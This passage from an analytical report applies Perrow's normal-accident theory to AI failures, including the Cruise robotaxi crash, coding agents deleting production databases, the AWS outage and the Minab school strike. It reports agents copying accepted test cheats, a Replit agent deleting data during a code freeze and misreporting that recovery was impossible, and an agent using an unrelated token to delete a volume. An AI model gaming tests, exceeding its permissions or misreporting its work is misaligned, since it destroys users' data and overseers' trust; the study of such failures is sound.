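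The spread also depended on the task. On one of the two problems the networks worked on, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). Clearing the context between tasks may therefore be a simple way to contain the problem.

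The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore change with the setting.

These results are strong evidence that one agent's failure can spread to others, at least when the agents share a model and a record of their work. But this cascade, like others among agents, is closer to a component failure accident than to a normal accident, because it starts from a single flaw in the tests. The harder problem for developers is that an agent can pass safety tests on its own and still fail in a team.

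### Strong coupling and the cost of isolation

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a 2025 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, had predicted this pattern from earlier literature. In its account of strong coupling, harmful behavior spreads because agents rely on each other even when the others are doing damage, not because similar agents independently make the same mistake. How far the behavior spreads depends on the network's layout, how behavior passes between agents and the agents' abilities.

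Vaid's experiments partly separate these two causes. In teams of 256 copies of one model with an empty record, only two of 159 agents cheated, so similarity and numbers alone had little effect. Connections between agents mattered much more. But every agent in the large networks used the same model, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture of models would have stopped the spread. Cheating rose from 26% to 34% when the links were reshuffled so that an agent's neighbors were seldom linked to each other, but the experiment had little statistical power to confirm this difference.

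The Fraunhofer study also describes *lack of system-level safety*, in which agents that are safe individually behave unsafely as a group. It cites experiments showing that researchers could not predict a group's behavior by adding up the results for each model. The study itself contributes scenarios, including one about agents that trade electricity and manage a power grid. The scenarios help identify what to test but do not measure how likely any failure is.

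Cutting the connections between agents also causes problems. The study cites an experiment in which two agents had to collect items in a simulated grid without communicating. They chased each other instead of dividing up the area, and often blocked each other when they had to use a narrow passage. Loose coupling therefore has to mean more than cutting off communication, since agents may need to exchange plans or warnings without also being able to copy each other's unapproved work.

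None of this shows that failures spread too fast for people to stop. Vaid's agents worked in rounds, so a supervisor could have paused the work between rounds, but the experiments included no supervisors. The closest evidence is that a warning worked much better when the cheat carried no label than after the system had labeled it accepted, so a late correction may fail even when there is plenty of time. Vaid suggests labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and recommends testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

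## Records of failures in civilian AI systems

Vaid's experiments showed that one agent's failure can spread to others, but Vaid had planted the initial flaw. The prediction that AI will have normal accidents is about systems people already depend on, such as taxis and company databases. By late 2026, there had been enough public failures of these systems to start checking the prediction. The most useful cases are those documented by an investigation or by the company itself, because a headline rarely gives enough detail to tell a normal accident from other kinds.

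### A three-part test

Perrow's definition of a system accident provides three criteria:

1. Several failures interacted in a way that the people running the system did not expect.
2. The operators could not understand what was happening in time to act on it.
3. Tight coupling blocked recovery, because the system had no slack in which to stop the damage or undo it.

An accident that meets all three criteria is a system accident. An accident is a component failure accident if one or more parts failed and the damage followed in a way that people already knew about or could easily recognize. If the evidence does not settle which type an accident is, the case is undecidable.

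The first criterion refers to the people running the system because a stricter version would exclude even Three Mile Island, where an engineer at another organization had described nearly the same sequence in advance. The first criterion still excludes the 2018 Uber crash, since Uber's managers knew about the hazards. The second criterion concerns understanding rather than speed. When a dam breaks, for example, people can see what has happened even though they have no time to stop the water.

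### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote about the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and draws safety lessons that neither firm was asked to consider.

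The woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds before (−) or after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's software predicts paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but does not consider that they might collide |
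| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders the taxi to brake and steer because something is in the way |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
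| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi, which is still pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel sensors disagree with one another, and the taxi begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. According to Exponent's summary, the taxi might still have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman, using figures from the same report, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have been enough. The taxi was traveling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 meters per second. By a rough calculation, assuming a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, it needed v²/2a, or about 4.2 meters, to stop. She was 6.6 meters away, which left 2.3 meters, or 0.28 seconds, for the software to react and the brakes to engage, but the software took about half a second just to send the command.

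The second movement is better evidence of a normal accident, because it took two separate errors. The software's response to a collision depended partly on where it had last tracked nearby objects. The taxi's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the rule for a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and should have stayed there, but its map misplaced the edge of the lane. According to Exponent, correcting either error would probably have kept the taxi where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault.

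The pullover was a safety measure meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed it to act so quickly because the public had criticized its stranded taxis for blocking streets. If so, the measure reduced one risk and added another, as Perrow would have expected.

The crash also meets the other two criteria. Nobody was in the taxi, and it paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving, so the remote staff had no chance to understand the situation, and the software did not wait for their approval. Another automatic safeguard eventually stopped the taxi after detecting the mismatch between the wheels. Without that safeguard, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, which would add the slack missing in this crash.

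The main doubt is whether Cruise should have expected this. Its employees called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical." Koopman replies that, whatever caused the collision, designers can require a car to detect where everyone is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. Koopman's reply is the same one that system-safety engineers give to Perrow. It is a good argument that Cruise could have prevented the accident, but it does not show that anyone at Cruise had foreseen it.

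Cruise also had an interest in making the crash look unforeseeable. Its chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" when the company decided to keep its other taxis running. Exponent's report has many redactions, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both it and the Quinn Emanuel report present Cruise as favorably as possible. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. On the present evidence the crash is a system accident, but it should count as a component failure if the redacted pages show that engineers knew a taxi could drive off with someone underneath.

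Cruise's response to the crash failed for a more ordinary reason. The people involved had hours to act, but nobody passed on the evidence that the car had dragged the woman. A remote operator had seen her on the hood and heard the bumps, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. But Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not clearly learn about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning.

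### Coding agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should not change anything, but the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. After Lemkin described the episode on X, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that this should never have been possible and that the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and production databases.

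The deletion was a component failure accident, since it does not meet the first criterion. One agent ran a destructive command, and the only safeguard against it was a written instruction. Lemkin also quickly understood what had happened. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, which might have made the loss permanent, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

The data loss at PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies, is harder to classify. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. The company's founder gave one account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and its hosting company, Railway, gave another (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

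They agree on most of the sequence. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete production data. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

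On Saturday, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. It kept separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that it had restored the data by April 27, apparently in full. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Operators at Three Mile Island were also misled by a display, a valve light that kept them from seeing a failure.

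Some of this was unexpected, and Railway's chief executive told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible." But Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post that the deletion code skipped the delay if a request lacked certain information. Crane also lists several earlier cases in which Cursor's agents had reportedly run destructive commands against instructions. Nine months after the Replit case, people who gave coding agents access to live systems had good reason to expect a failure like this.

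The second criterion is enough to classify the accident as a component failure. The system was tightly coupled, and nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, but the deletion was easy enough to understand that Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The third criterion only partly supports this classification, because PocketOS was without its data for a weekend but got it back.

Crane gives much weight to the agent's written "confession," which listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the action. The token and the deletion command are better evidence, since people can check them.

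The two companies also disagree about permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though Railway had not made the choice obvious. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such losses are "tool failures," not agent failures. The article appeared on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Railway's remedy supports Madden's argument, because the 48-hour delay applied to every deletion and would have protected PocketOS whatever the agent did.

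A third agent failure, in July 2026, is known in less detail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only some of the data. This looks like another component failure, but it can't be classified without a technical account of why the agent confused the databases and why the backups were incomplete. If a single hidden setting had caused both, for example, the developer might have had no way to see the danger.

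Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September. Another agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). As such cases accumulate, later ones become harder to call system accidents, because it is less believable that the people involved did not expect them.

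Some failures during testing may have been more serious. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models under evaluation had gained access to other organizations' systems. These failures matter for containing AI, but because they happened during evaluation, they are weak evidence for or against a prediction about deployed systems.

### An outage without AI decisions

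Amazon Web Services rents computers and software to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, its services in Northern Virginia began to fail, and many websites and apps failed with them. In its published account, Amazon attributes the outage to automation that followed fixed rules. The outage is therefore a useful comparison for failures in AI systems, because if it was a normal accident, AI did not cause it.

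The trouble began with the program that updated the internet address of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Amazon ran three copies of this program so that the service could survive the loss of one. Each could install a new plan, which was a list of the machines that should receive traffic. The failure then developed in four steps:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then became unusually slow.
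2. Meanwhile, a second copy installed a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy finished its work and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which was now in use, so DynamoDB's address had no machines behind it.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Each rule made sense on its own, since the check kept old plans from replacing new ones and the cleanup removed plans that nobody should have needed. They failed together because the result of the check was out of date by the time the slow copy acted on it. The backup arrangement contributed to the failure, as it did with the sensors and bomber at Thule.

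Engineers found the fault in about 50 minutes and restored the address less than two hours later. By then the failure had spread to Amazon's system for managing rented servers, which used DynamoDB to renew its *leases*, or temporary claims, on physical machines. Many leases had expired, and renewing them all took so long that leases expired again before the system finished. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because new servers had not yet received their network settings, and engineers had to turn off part of that safeguard too. The server service recovered fully after about 14 hours.

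The outage meets all three criteria. Engineers understood the first fault fairly quickly, but by then it had set off others, and fixing it did not end the outage. This is a clearer example of a system accident than any of the AI cases, because Amazon described the interaction in detail and no single part behaved very strangely.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

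Five outages in a week may look connected, but some clusters occur by chance. Suppose that outages this large happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in any particular week is

1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

If outages are independent, the chance that at least one week in a year has five or more outages is about 17%. Their timing is therefore weak evidence of a common cause. This calculation does not prove that the outages were independent, because the true average may be lower, which would make such a cluster much less likely.

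AI had an indirect part in at least one of them. Organizations were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, this is closer to structural risk than to an accident by an AI system, because AI changed how quickly people felt they had to act. Whether the outage was also a system accident depends on whether the patch simply failed or interacted with something else in a way that confused the engineers.

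### Results of the test

| Case | Unexpected interaction | Operators could not understand in time | Coupling blocked recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | System accident |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | No | No | Component failure |
| AWS, October 2025 (no AI decisions) | Yes | Yes, as the outage spread | Yes | System accident |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Partly | No | For about three days | Component failure |
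| Claude Opus 5 database deletion, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Undecidable |
| NSA outage, November 2026 (indirect role for AI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Undecidable |

Only one of the four AI failures was a system accident. We cannot infer that a quarter of all AI accidents are system accidents, because we chose these cases for their publicity and documentation rather than at random.

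The coding agents failed in short, simple ways because each worked more or less alone, held permissions that were too broad, and could do great damage with one command. Tight coupling was enough to make them dangerous without much interactive complexity. The Cruise taxi had more parts that could affect one another, including its tracking software, map and rules for responding to a collision. Coding agents may become more like the taxi as companies connect them to each other and to more tools.

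The level of documentation may also affect the results. The two system accidents have the most detailed technical accounts. Less thorough accounts often stop at the first plausible cause, which makes an accident look simpler than it was. Without Exponent's analysis, the Cruise crash would look like one failure to detect a pedestrian, and nobody outside the company would know about the map. Some of the component failures in the table might therefore turn out to be system accidents if someone investigated them as thoroughly.

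### What incident databases count

A few well-documented cases cannot show how common normal accidents are. The AI Incident Database covers many more cases, and its numbering has reached 1697, but many of its entries are not accidents. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used license-plate readers to track a woman and her romantic partners. The readers presumably worked as intended, so this was misuse.

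Incident numbers also do not follow the order of events. Incident 445 is the Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 in 2003, which happened long before most of the events with lower numbers. A rise in the total partly reflects how quickly editors add old cases.

Even a list of accidents in the order they happened would be hard to interpret. The number of reported accidents, *N*, is roughly

N = E × p × r

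where *E* is the amount of use, *p* is the chance of an accident per use, and *r* is the share of accidents that someone reports. Suppose that use grows tenfold, the chance of an accident falls by half, and the share that people report doubles. The count then rises tenfold even though each use has become safer. Publicity can raise *r*, and so can new reporting duties.

The total also does not show how many of the accidents were system accidents. If reports rise from 100 to 1,000 and the share of system accidents stays at 5%, their number rises from 5 to 50. If the share falls from 5% to 0.5%, their number stays at 5. Distinguishing these cases requires classifying the accidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, gives a narrower count of 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Leaving out attacks helps separate accidents from misuse, but it does not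 separate system accidents from component failures. Cyera also sells protection against such damage, which gives it a reason to include doubtful cases.

Press reporting affects which cases enter a database and what the entries contain. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as Incident 1469, based on three reports. One of them, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25," but April 25 was a Saturday. The database's entry has the correct date.

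A more serious error appears in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the loss of the database and "all backups." Crane also believed this at first, but Railway's copies at another site had survived. The OECD counts the event as an incident because it harmed PocketOS and its customers. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but the classification would be the same whether the agent had made one simple mistake or ten failures had interacted.

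Early accident reports can be wrong in opposite directions, as they were after the Cruise crash. The first news stories blamed the taxi for the whole collision and did not mention the Nissan. The fire department's statement had described only a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle. Cruise then tried to correct the story by showing journalists a video, but it ended before the taxi dragged the woman, the movement that makes the crash a system accident. Cruise's managers did not correct this omission after they learned the full sequence. Exponent's explanation of the dragging became public only in January 2024, almost four months after the crash.

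Journalists also prefer unusual stories. An agent that apologizes for destroying a database makes a better headline than a scheduled program that does the same damage, and several headlines about these cases quote the apology. This preference probably makes agents look more accident-prone than older software. However, companies can keep many failures private, especially if no customer notices. These two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no good reason to think they cancel out.

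### The forecasts of 2021 and 2023

In *AI Accidents*, an early forecast from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote that without action, AI accidents in general would become "far more common and destructive." They expected three types of failure. In a *robustness* failure, an unfamiliar input makes a system malfunction. In a *specification* failure, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In an *assurance* failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control it.

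These types describe how an AI system goes wrong, whereas Perrow's describe how failures combine. The Cruise crash was a robustness failure, because the software could not handle a person thrown into the taxi's path by another car. It was also an assurance failure, because nobody could stop the taxi in time. But either kind of failure can occur without a system accident.

Arnold and Toner also named five conditions that make accidents more likely or severe, and several fit the later cases well. One is operation too fast for people to intervene, as at Cruise and PocketOS. Another is the use of one model in many places. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the crash because a flaw in shared software could affect the whole fleet. A third is untrained users. Abdelwahab writes that people who come to Railway through AI agents have a much wider range of experience than the platform was built for.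 The other two are system complexity, which contributed to the Cruise crash, and competitive pressure. Koopman suspects that business interests led Cruise to remove its safety drivers too early, but this motive is undocumented.

The forecast is harder to judge because it included no numbers or dates. The total number of AI accidents has very probably risen, if only because people use AI so much more, but it is unknown whether the rate per use has risen. Cruise said that the 2023 crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one injury in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

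The civilian cases here give less support to the word "destructive." Arnold and Toner imagined a skin cancer app whose errors led to hundreds of deaths, and an autopilot that crashed an airliner into a hotel. The Cruise crash severely injured one person, and PocketOS and Lemkin recovered their data. Because the imagined scenarios only illustrated what could happen, their absence does not refute the forecast. The forecast was also conditional on a lack of action, but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Railway and Replit changed their products.

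In January 2023, Bianchi and colleagues predicted something more specific, a normal accident in Perrow's sense. If the verdict above is right, the Cruise crash nine months later fulfilled that prediction, though in a slightly different way than they expected. They had expected tight coupling to come later, but Cruise's taxis already passed information from tracking to prediction to planning with no person in between.

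They also connected Perrow's theory with much weaker examples than the Cruise crash, such as children who used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to order toys without their parents' knowledge. This shows that a voice assistant can be tightly coupled to a credit card, but the case does not meet at least the second and third criteria, because a parent can see at once what happened and return the toys.

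One system accident in nearly four years is enough to confirm a prediction that one would happen eventually, but it is weak evidence about whether AI makes such accidents more likely. The AWS outage met the same criteria, and it involved software that followed fixed rules. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare systems that do similar work with and without it, measure how much people use each, and investigate failures in both with equal care. They could do this for injuries by comparing driverless taxis with human-driven ones. For accidents like the one at PocketOS, companies would also have to record how often their employees and ordinary scripts delete production databases, since those deletions seldom make the news.

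## AI and automated weapons in recent wars

Cruise and Amazon published detailed accounts of their failures, but armed forces rarely do. This makes the military predictions harder to check than the civilian ones, even though recent wars have involved much more automation than the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Journalists and investigators have nevertheless closely examined one accident, an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026.

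### The strike in Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour into the war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Some early reports gave a toll of at least 175. Just Security, a legal and policy website, identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no country in the war except the United States was known to have.

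People set a Tomahawk missile's target, so the dispute about AI is over how the school came to be on the target list.

The building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, which was relaying American coverage of the Pentagon's investigation. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

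That database still listed the site as military. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used outdated data to create the target coordinates.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, lists the causes that US officials gave to the press: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the main warning was the analyst's note, it may have been missed rather than ignored. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, describes it as a note that nobody ever saw. The nuclear industry had lost track of a warning in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

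### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user in the Pentagon's public demonstrations can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that this cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. Maven also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarize documents.

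According to O'Connor, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month with Maven's help. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds.

Accounts differ on whether Maven picked the school. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate target," taken from a list that Central Command had maintained for decades. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that Claude did not directly create targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended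 the school site. These accounts are partly compatible, because Maven could have recommended an entry that people had put on the list years before.

According to CCTV, investigators found that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

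Maven may have worked as designed, since former officials told O'Connor that the military's AI systems mostly did. But if staff wrongly thought Maven was checking the data, they would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Operators at Three Mile Island took the same kind of false assurance from the valve light. To judge how much Palantir is to blame, we would need to know what its contract required and what its trainers told the staff.

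Better use of AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti reports that people normally reviewed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if anything looked odd, could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab. The staff may therefore have trusted one program too much and not used a more useful one.

### Whether the pace of targeting mattered

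Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also lists compressed timelines among the failures that Bloomberg's sources described.

However, the 86-second average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and do most of the work before a war begins. The military had seven years after the analyst's note to correct this entry.

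Pace matters more clearly for the total number of mistakes. If a force attacks *N* targets, a share *e* of its target records are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is

N × e × (1 − c)

The real error rates are secret, but suppose for illustration that one record in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. A force that attacks 100 targets should then expect 0.05 wrong strikes, and one that attacks 13,000 should expect 6.5. Reviewers would have to catch 99% of the errors to keep the expected number at 0.05 for 1,000 targets. Faster targeting therefore requires better review to keep wrong strikes from increasing, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own.

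Leaders had reasons to value speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react." By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper was reporting that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of pressure structural, although the United States faced much weaker forces and could probably have taken more time to examine a school-sized building next to a base.

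### What the Pentagon has disclosed

Officials told American media, as cited by CCTV, that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. On May 19, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer found that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame.

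The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, disputed the mission's reasoning. On November 26 O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not yet published its findings, so most of what the public knows about Maven's part comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own offices by blaming the software or the analysts.

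### A data error that human review did not catch

The strike does not meet the first criterion for a system accident, which is an interaction that the people running the system did not expect. Military planners have long known that strikes based on old target data can kill civilians. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on maps and databases that did not show its current location. At Minab the wrong record passed from the database to the planners, then the reviewers, then the missile, and each step worked as one would expect with a bad record.

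The staff could also have understood the situation in time. Reviewers who compared recent images with older ones could have seen the playground, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. As far as we know, the staff saw no sign of trouble, so they were not struggling to interpret contradictory signals.

The strike only partly meets the third criterion. Nobody can undo a missile strike, but the process before launch had plenty of slack, including at least a day for the final review. Based on the reported facts, Minab was a component failure accident, in which a data error led to a failure of human review.

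The belief that Maven would flag old data is the best argument for the other verdict. Analysts may have relied on the software to catch errors while its makers relied on the analysts, leaving no effective safeguard. Sagan and UNIDIR had both warned about this kind of redundancy. The checks also shared a weakness, a common-mode failure in the data, because reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, whether or not Maven displayed it. The catch rate for outdated records could therefore have been near zero even if the average rate, *c* in the formula, was high.

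Even so, a common-mode failure does not make an accident normal in Perrow's sense, and a single correction to the main database would probably have prevented this one. It could still count as a normal accident if the unpublished findings describe a more unusual interaction, for example if Maven merged two records or hid the date of the imagery.

Several writers reject the question of whether AI or people were to blame. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have amplified an existing failure even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Officials called the first a "tragic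 incident" and the second a "tragic mistake." Human Rights Watch said that Minab could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake," because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. The earlier strikes make it hard to treat Minab as a new kind of accident, but they do not show that AI made no difference to it.

### Friendly fire and autonomous drones

Minab was a planned attack on a fixed site. Scharre and others mostly made predictions about weapons that react to moving targets, so air defenses and drones are a closer comparison.

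In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which had been defending ships in the Red Sea against attacks from Yemen, shot down an American F/A-18. Both crew members survived. The ship also fired at a second American fighter and missed. The *Gettysburg* used Aegis, the combat system that the *Vincennes* had carried in 1988, but its captain made the decision to fire. Navy investigators faulted that decision, along with poor support from the crew, too little training with the rest of the carrier group, and problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft.

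Early in the Iran war, Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Some press reports instead attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If those reports are right, an automated ground system may have played little part.

The best-known claim about an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that government-aligned forces had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had chosen targets on their own in those attacks, or had killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer said that an operator had to select the target.

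Drones in Ukraine have often used a more limited kind of autonomy. An operator picks a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch in case jamming cuts the connection. New Scientist reported in 2023 that drones made by the Ukrainian company Saker had also carried out a few attacks without human oversight. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, so the developer did not see the problem as limited to Maven.

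| Case | What the automation did | Who chose to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Could find and attack a target without a data link | Disputed |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Tracked aircraft and guided the missiles | The ship's captain |
| Minab, 2026 | Helped planners organize and choose targets | People, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, possibly a fighter pilot |
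| Drones in Ukraine | Usually steered the last stretch | Usually an operator |

### Mass fratricide by identical weapons

None of these incidents is a documented case of mass fratricide, which in Scharre's model requires a shared flaw or a hack that turns many copies of a weapon against their own side. The loss of three jets over Kuwait had the most similar result, but nobody has publicly traced it to the same error in identical software. On the *Gettysburg*, one crew repeated its mistake within minutes. Scharre had argued that people limit the damage by noticing an error and stopping, but this crew did not notice its error before firing the second missile.

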